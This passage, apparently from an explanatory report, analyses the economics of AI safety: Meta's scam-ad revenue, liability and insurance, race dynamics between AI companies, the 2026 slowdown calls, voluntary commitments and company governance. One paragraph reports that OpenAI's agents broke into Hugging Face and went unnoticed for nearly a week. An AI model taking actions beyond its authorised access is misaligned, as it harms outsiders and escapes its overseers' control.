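Documents that Reuters obtained from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, come closer to a written private cost-benefit analysis. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reports, the first of which appeared in November 2025. Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. A document from November 2024 put revenue from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, and stated that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Another document described fines as certain and put them at up to $1 billion.

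If fines are the only loss, the deterrence condition fails even when p and d both equal 1, because L is at most $1 billion while G is $3.5 billion in half a year. More monitoring wouldn't make the condition hold, since it can't raise p above 1. Fortune (2025) described this reasoning as treating fines as a cost of doing business.

The other documents contain mixed evidence. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to likely scammers who fell below that threshold. According to one document, the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take steps that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of revenue. But Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1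 per cent to 5.8 per cent by 2027. A company that cared only about fines would presumably have planned a smaller cut, unless it expected fines to rise or users to leave.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced, and said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

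Meta's work in China fits this defence less well. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned content's share of Chinese advertising revenue from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even so, Meta had found measures that worked and stopped using some of them. The documents show why stopping could be profitable, but they don't prove that profit was the reason.

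### Lawsuits over AI products

The evidence about AI products is thinner than the evidence about the Pinto and Meta's advertising, neither of which involved a decision about building an AI model, and it consists largely of allegations. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told her to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death (Factkeepers, *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*, 2026). Kentucky has sued Character.AI, alleging that its software exposed minors to self-harm and psychological manipulation.

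An earlier lawsuit is closer to the invented launch decision. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death. If the allegation about testing is true, OpenAI accepted a greater risk to users to be first. But a court could hold OpenAI responsible without finding that anyone there had compared the harm with the profit. Evidence of such a comparison would probably have to come from internal documents, as it did with Ford and Meta.

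People outside the company have also suffered losses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, takes this account from Reuters and describes the stolen data as fairly harmless. OpenAI's slowness suggests poor oversight rather than a calculated choice, but the break-in still raises Porcaro's question of who should pay when a model harms an outsider.

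### Strict liability

Under the usual rule of *negligence*, a victim has to show that the company was careless. *Strict liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable to anyone the tiger hurts.

Law professor Deven Desai, in an article republished by Factkeepers, distinguishes two kinds of strict liability. The first, product liability, protects people who are hurt while using a product. The second covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The classic statement of the second is an 1868 British judgment about someone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". An agent that breaks out of a test environment fits this description well, but an ordinary chatbot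 fits it less well because the rule doesn't cover common activities.

Strict liability would change the invented company's decision when the victims are bystanders. If it had to pay for the full $500 million of harm on discovery, its expected loss would be at least $150 million, and the fix would be worth its cost even if p were as low as 0.08. Victims would not have to prove what the managers knew, which is hard when the evidence is in the company's own files. The company would also have to account for any risk that remained after it had taken every reasonable precaution. Porcaro thinks advanced AI always carries some such risk.

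The judgment-proof problem limits these benefits. Shavell shows that when assets are limited, strict liability can produce less care than negligence. Suppose a company has $150 million, which is less than the harm it might cause, and a $40 million fix would reduce the chance of that harm from 0.3 to 0.1. Under strict liability, the fix saves the company an expected 0.2 × $150 million, or $30 million, so the company skips it. Under negligence, if a court would accept the fix as reasonable care, the company escapes liability by buying it. The fix then saves an expected 0.3 × $150 million, or $45 million, so the company buys it.

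Liability has political support. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be.

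It is also unclear whether the developer or the user should pay, since both influence what a model does. If one of them always paid, the other would have little reason to prevent harm, whether that meant a business no longer giving an agent reckless instructions or a developer fixing a flaw that only it could find. Courts could divide the cost, but until they have done so in several cases, a company can't estimate L with much confidence.

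Kahn also objects that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The concern about open-source AI seems the most serious. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it or supervise its use, and may earn nothing from it to pay claims. If strict liability discouraged the release of a small translation model, that would be a real loss. But if a model can help strangers break into a power company, discouraging its release may be the right result.

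Strict liability would also leave some victims without a remedy. Courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so strict liability would probably do little for the Turkish news sites that lost their traffic after Google changed its search engine.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make the threat of a lawsuit effective against companies that can't pay, but they may not buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses the victim would otherwise have borne.

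Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined what happens when the law requires insurance. A person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million in harm faces an expected liability of $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, that person pays a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, it can charge the careful ones less.

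The invented company from the earlier example owns $120 million and faces a $200 million court award. A fair premium for full cover would be $60 million with the flaw and nothing without it, so the company would pay $40 million for the fix. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the flaw, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would skip the fix. Shavell concludes that in such cases it may be better to require a minimum level of assets, although this keeps out some small companies whose products would do more good than harm.

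AI insurers therefore need to know what happens inside the companies they insure, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to learn. They also have few past claims to base premiums on, and a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. If insurers won't offer cover, a law requiring AI companies to have it would in effect ban them from operating. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help a market develop.

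*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the leading AI companies fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Engineers from rival companies could judge a safety test better than an ordinary insurer could, and they would have a reason to be strict, because their own employers would share the bill. But they might also agree on undemanding standards that suited them all. The American nuclear industry has a comparable arrangement, in which every reactor operator must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The law also caps the industry's total liability, however, so the public still carries the risk of the worst accidents.

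## Competition between AI companies

A company that stops to fix a flaw may lose customers to a faster rival. If AI companies belonged to a mutual insurer, they would have a reason to want their rivals to be careful, because members would share the cost of each other's claims.

Suppose again that p is 0.3 and discovery is immediate, so the invented company expects to lose $60 million if it launches with the flaw. The fix costs $40 million, so it is worth making. Now suppose a competitor is about to release a similar model. During the three-month delay, customers will sign up with the competitor and many will stay, which costs the company another $50 million. G rises to $90 million, so the company launches the flawed model, even though its managers have judged the risk correctly and would rather fix the flaw. The fix would save money only if p were above 0.45.

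If the competitor finds a flaw in its own model, it faces the same calculation. Both companies may then launch flawed models, and neither gains customers from the other.

### Race to the bottom

In a *race to the bottom*, rivals each take less care so they can move faster, and all end up worse off than if none had. As Askell and colleagues describe it, one company spends less on safety and moves up in the race. The others expect to fall behind, so they spend less too. All of them end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. In the extreme case, they keep cutting safety spending until winning is barely worth it.

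Competition often helps customers even when it hurts companies, as in a price war, but a race to cut safety can hurt the companies, their customers and bystanders. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race in this way. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make unsafe products expensive for companies in established industries. Competition is therefore most dangerous where the penalties for unsafe products are weak.

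### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each launch a model and earn the following profits, in tens of millions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10 each | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | 5 each |

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each rush or be careful. If B is careful, A earns 14 by rushing and 10 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 5 by rushing and 2 by being careful. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and earn 5, although each would earn 10 if both were careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the real companies as being in one.

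The companies can do better if they compete again at every launch. Suppose each is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes at every later launch. A company that rushes first gains 14 − 10 = 4 now but loses 10 − 5 = 5 at each later launch. If a dollar of profit from the next launch is worth δ dollars today, the later losses are worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. Being careful is at least as profitable as rushing if these losses are at least 4, which requires δ to be at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 5), or about 0.44.

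This discount factor combines the return on money with the chance that there will be another launch. δ is about 0.91, well above the threshold, if launches are a year apart, the discount rate is 10 per cent and the next launch is certain. But patience doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both companies will rush every time if each expects the other to.

Cooperation is harder when companies cannot see each other's conduct. A company that loses customers may not know whether its rival skipped tests or built a better product. If a company has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each rushed launch, the minimum weight that companies must give future profits for cooperation to last rises from 0.44 to about 0.89. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a one-in-twenty chance that there will be no next launch is then enough to make rushing more profitable.

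Cooperation also breaks down if the companies expect a final winner. If both know that a launch is the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both rush. They then have no reason to hold back at the launch before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier launch. Uncertainty about which launch will be the last helps, but less so when the race is likely to end soon. If the companies think there is a 60 per cent chance that this launch settles the race, δ falls to about 0.36. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game than a repeated one.

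*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game by Domingos and Han. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company that has made the most progress wins a prize of 100. The unsafe choice earns 1.4 more in every round but builds up a risk that matters only later. Real companies have lawyers and boards, so such games can't be used to estimate how often a company would choose unsafe development, but the results suggest paying particular attention to companies that have fallen behind.

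### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A high μ means that capability matters more than taking risks.

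Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if it is above 1. Teams therefore take more risk when they have more rivals (higher n), dislike them more (higher e), or gain more from cutting corners (lower μ).

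The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk. In a race between two fully informed teams, halving enmity (e) lowers it from 42 to 23 per cent.

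In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But it is sometimes safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. If e and μ are both 0.5, for example, two teams face a 67 per cent risk when they know each other's capabilities as well as their own, and a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues study a single race, in which nobody can reward a rival for restraint, so their work does not show that AI companies should keep more secrets. In a repeated race, companies need to see whether their rivals are keeping to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. In the pattern it analyses, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a certain distance beyond what is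 known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are tied, both pause unless they are already too far beyond what is known to be safe. The threat of racing later gives each a reason to pause now.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model of this type, by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So information about a rival's capabilities can tempt a company in a single race but reassure it in a repeated one. Information about how carefully a rival tests its AI systems is safer to share than information about how capable they are, because it helps companies trust each other without revealing how close the race is.

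Armstrong and colleagues also make the optimistic assumption that a disaster is as bad for the winning team as for everyone else. In reality, much of the harm can fall on people outside the company.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly when they expect others to do the same. Each corresponds to a number in the two-company game.

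| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | A higher chance that the rival is careful |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 10 rises |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rival rushes | 2 rises |
| Low advantage | Rushing past a careful rival gains little | 14 falls |
| Shared downside | Both suffer if both rush | 5 falls |

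Trust alone can't make companies careful in the one-off game, because rushing earns more whatever the rival does. If penalties cut the payoff for rushing against a careful rival from 14 to 9, a company would do better to be careful if it thought its rival was more than 75 per cent likely to be careful too. If a careful company also earned 4 instead of 2 when its rival rushed, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

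Trust between AI companies has been low. In 2023 an open letter asked them all to pause training for six months, but none did. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow. There has been some progress since. According to ABC News, OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic's position resembles the conditional strategy in the repeated game, and it depends on the companies being able to check on each other.

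The shared benefit of slowing down has probably grown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of research on control could greatly reduce the risk.

AI companies remain highly exposed to competition. Even the employees who called for a slowdown in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. Customers could move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run, as Mills points out. Any American agreement to slow down would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

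The advantage from rushing is large and may be growing. Askell and colleagues expect companies to be more tempted to rush when the leaders are close together. Amodei says AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, so a company might turn a short lead into a long one. Companies that believe this have a reason to act as if the next launch will settle the competition.

One AI company's failures can hurt the others, and this has become easier to see. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which would hurt careful companies along with careless ones.

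### Reasons to doubt that speed wins

Being early may be worth less than these models assume. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can learn from the leader's research, the market and new regulations, and they cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. For the invented company, the fix is still worthwhile if the rival takes less than $20 million of business during the delay.

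The AI market gives some support to both views. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. But most of the American users in Zou's survey still use ChatGPT as their main assistant. Releasing later seems to have hurt Anthropic more with consumers than with businesses, though one company's success isn't enough to show which view is right.

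Safety can also be a selling point. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the developer may invest too little, because other firms receive part of the benefit. This result is theoretical, and the firms may still invest less than the public needs. It is least reassuring about developers, which are the companies racing to build the models.

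A careful leader might also raise the standard for everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for talented staff, but Amodei has an interest in believing it. Better evidence would be a rival voluntarily copying an expensive practice. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and later that month a voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House encouraged similar steps. Anthropic's example may have contributed to the accord, but so may political pressure. Amodei also admits that this strategy works best for the leading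 company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

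A profit-seeking company can have a financial reason to ask for limits on itself. In the two-company game, each company would accept a rule that forced both to be careful, because it would earn 10 instead of 5. But a company might also welcome a rule that kept out new competitors. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would serve the companies it regulates. He argues that only large companies can absorb the fixed costs. A $10 million annual audit, for example, would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half from a start-up with $20 million.

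Amodei had answered this charge in August, saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The details of a law matter more here than anyone's motives. If it exempted small developers, incumbents would bear most of the cost. If it required the same expensive audit of every developer, Sacks would have a good point. But small models can also be dangerous, so a blanket exemption would carry a risk.

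Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were insincere. This is too harsh, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. Slowing down alone is still useful evidence of sincerity, because the company risks falling behind. Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. These steps suggest the companies meant at least part of what they said, although short pauses after serious incidents could also be ordinary prudence.

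### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed on 12 September to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

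American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever the justification. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so the case depends partly on whether a series of public endorsements amounts to one. The replies Berkowitz quotes set no speed, date or penalty, so they look like weak evidence of an agreement, but private talks about pausing could strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

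A more effective pact would be easier to challenge under antitrust law. Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies its rivals, which then pause work on similar models. Such a scheme needs firm commitments, ways to check compliance and consequences for cheating, but all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A court might reject the defence that the pact protects the public, as the Supreme Court once rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the ground that it endangered safety. A company that lost could have to pay triple damages.

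Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Asking for both is consistent, since either regulation or an exemption could stop a race. But an exemption would let companies choose the limits themselves, and they might choose ones that protect their profits.

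Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when their models reached specified capability levels, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. The law would also bind any American company that planned to rush ahead while its rivals held back.

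## Promises and company structures meant to bind a company

Until Congress passes such a law, a company can try to bind itself. It can make a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise that the law doesn't require it to make or keep, or it can give people who don't profit from a launch the power to stop it. Either measure is valuable only if the company sticks to it when doing so is expensive.

### Time inconsistency

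A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is in someone's interest when they make it but not when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for dams there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People who expect this will build anyway.

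Suppose the invented company promises, a year before launch, to fix any serious flaw before it releases a model. The promise brings in $20 million of business from cautious customers. There is a one-in-four chance that the company will find a flaw just as a rival is about to release a similar model. The fix would then cost $90 million, while launching without it would bring an expected loss of $60 million, so keeping the promise would cost $30 million more than breaking it. A year ahead, the expected cost of keeping the promise is $7.5 million. That is less than the $20 million of business it brings in, so the promise is worth making even if the company fully intends to keep it.

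Then the flaw turns up and the rival is close. The customers have already signed, so the company gets the $20 million whether or not it keeps its promise, and breaking the promise saves it $30 million. Customers who foresee this won't pay for the promise, so the company loses $12.5 million of expected profit because it can't bind itself.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 may be an example of a promise that failed to bind a company. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous abilities before release. The Raine family alleges that the safety tests lasted a single week, which matches a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower told the Post that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. But OpenAI did run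 tests, so it arguably kept the letter of its promise.

### What makes a promise binding

A promise binds a company more tightly if its wording is precise, outsiders can see a breach, and a breach brings a penalty that someone other than the company can impose.

These features can partly substitute for one another. If outsiders would learn of the invented company's broken promise only by discovering the flaw, which has a 30% chance of happening, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, on top of the company's other losses, to deter the breach. If everyone could see the breach on launch day, an extra penalty of just over $30 million would be enough.

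The company could create such a penalty itself. For example, it could deposit $35 million with an outside trustee, who would give the money to charity if the company launched with a known, serious flaw. The trustee would need to see the test results, and the contract would have to define "serious". The contract would also have to prevent the company from canceling the arrangement at will, because otherwise the company would cancel it as soon as it found such a flaw.

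### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies followed in September. Apple joined in 2024. The promises included having people attack the companies' models to find faults, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

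In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own published documents contained enough evidence that it had met the requirement.

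| Share of indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 37–43% | Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score in the published version is 52 per cent, according to Wang and colleagues. Scores varied even more between promises. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them got these points automatically because they don't make such models. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. The average was 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report faults and 17 per cent for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

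Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Most of the promises didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company that described its defences against theft in full would help thieves. A company that keeps 80 per cent of its promises but documents only two-thirds of those would score about 53 per cent, the same as a company that keeps 53 per cent and documents them all. A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its promises, because Wang and colleagues had to rely on the company's own account.

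The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the promises better. If OpenAI already followed such practices before it signed, it might have scored nearly as well without promising anything.

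Vague wording made the promises easier to keep. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because they couldn't tell what the promises required. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a scheme that rewarded people for reporting problems with models but excluded many of those problems would arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes like this, which excluded tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

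The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and created no way to check compliance. Some people who spoke to Transformer still thought the promises were a good first step, since companies can adopt them faster than legislators can pass a law. That is fair, but regulation still needs to follow, and the companies had agreed to keep these promises only until regulations covered the same issues.

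### Anthropic's changing safety policy

A company's own policy can be much more precise than a joint pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter safeguards and security. Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet the requirements for them in time.

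| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause if safety measures fall behind; new tests at least every three months during training |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months; Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security requirement for the third level no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
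| 3.0, February 2026 | No firm promise to pause alone; regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals |

Anthropic said in 2024 that longer intervals would allow better tests, and admitted that it had finished one round three days late. This looks like an honest correction, since the delay did no obvious harm and Anthropic reported the breach itself.

The change of May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the security requirement about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that requirement. Protecting the weights from every employee with access to them may well have been impractical. But when a company discovers this just before the requirement takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether the promise was impractical or just too expensive to keep.

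The 2026 revision went furthest. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company gave three main reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had not made the rules it had hoped would follow, and no company could meet the strictest requirements on its own, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead.

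Critics can reply that competition was already fierce in 2023. A promise to pause was impressive only because rivals might not pause, so the fact that they haven't is a weak reason for dropping it. Chris Painter of METR, an independent evaluator, read a draft and praised its emphasis on public reporting, but he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

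Revising a promise can still be right. If Anthropic had stopped and a less careful company had taken its customers, the public might have been no safer. A company that keeps a requirement it knows it can't meet will also be tempted to interpret it loosely, which is worse than revising it honestly. But a company looking for an excuse would give the same reasons.

Outsiders can judge a revision by its timing and by whether it makes anything stricter. Anthropic's 2026 revision is mixed on these criteria. It added public risk reports and, in some cases, outside review, but it weakened the promise that would cost the most to keep, just as AI was becoming more dangerous. The revision would have been more convincing if it had needed an outsider's approval. Instead, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust that elects most of the directors.

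California now gives such policies some legal force. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The invented company would still come out ahead if it paid that fine to save $30 million. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### Structures meant to protect a mission

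Instead of making a promise about each decision, a company can change who makes the decisions.

A *nonprofit* has no owners, so nobody is entitled to its profits. OpenAI began as one in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but limited how much they could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity.

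A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the owners' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, not users or bystanders. The shareholders generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares, or shares worth $2 million in a listed company if that is less. Judges also defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires them to.

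Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, removes one source of bias because its trustees don't profit if a model launches early. But the trustees don't decide on launches themselves, and they depend on others to tell them what the tests found. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Investors need some protection against incompetent trustees, but they could use the same power against trustees who were doing their job.

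### OpenAI's board crisis and restructuring

OpenAI's structure faced a severe test on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and no investor could outvote them.

But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. If the board had refused to take him back, the company would have lost almost all its staff. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

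This isn't clear evidence that profit motives overrode safety concerns. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The directors also explained their decision badly, which made it easy to side with Altman. Still, any board that tried to stop a profitable launch could face the same revolt, and it might not hear about the launch in time. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

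Officials outside OpenAI had more success. In December 2024 the company announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under the final terms that October, the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the business and the right to appoint and remove the business's directors, who must consider only the mission on questions of safety. In return, investors no longer had a limit on their earnings.

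The nonprofit may have little control in practice while most of the same people sit on both boards. But the attorneys general could go to court, and OpenAI's employees could not sway them by threatening to resign.

### Amoral drift

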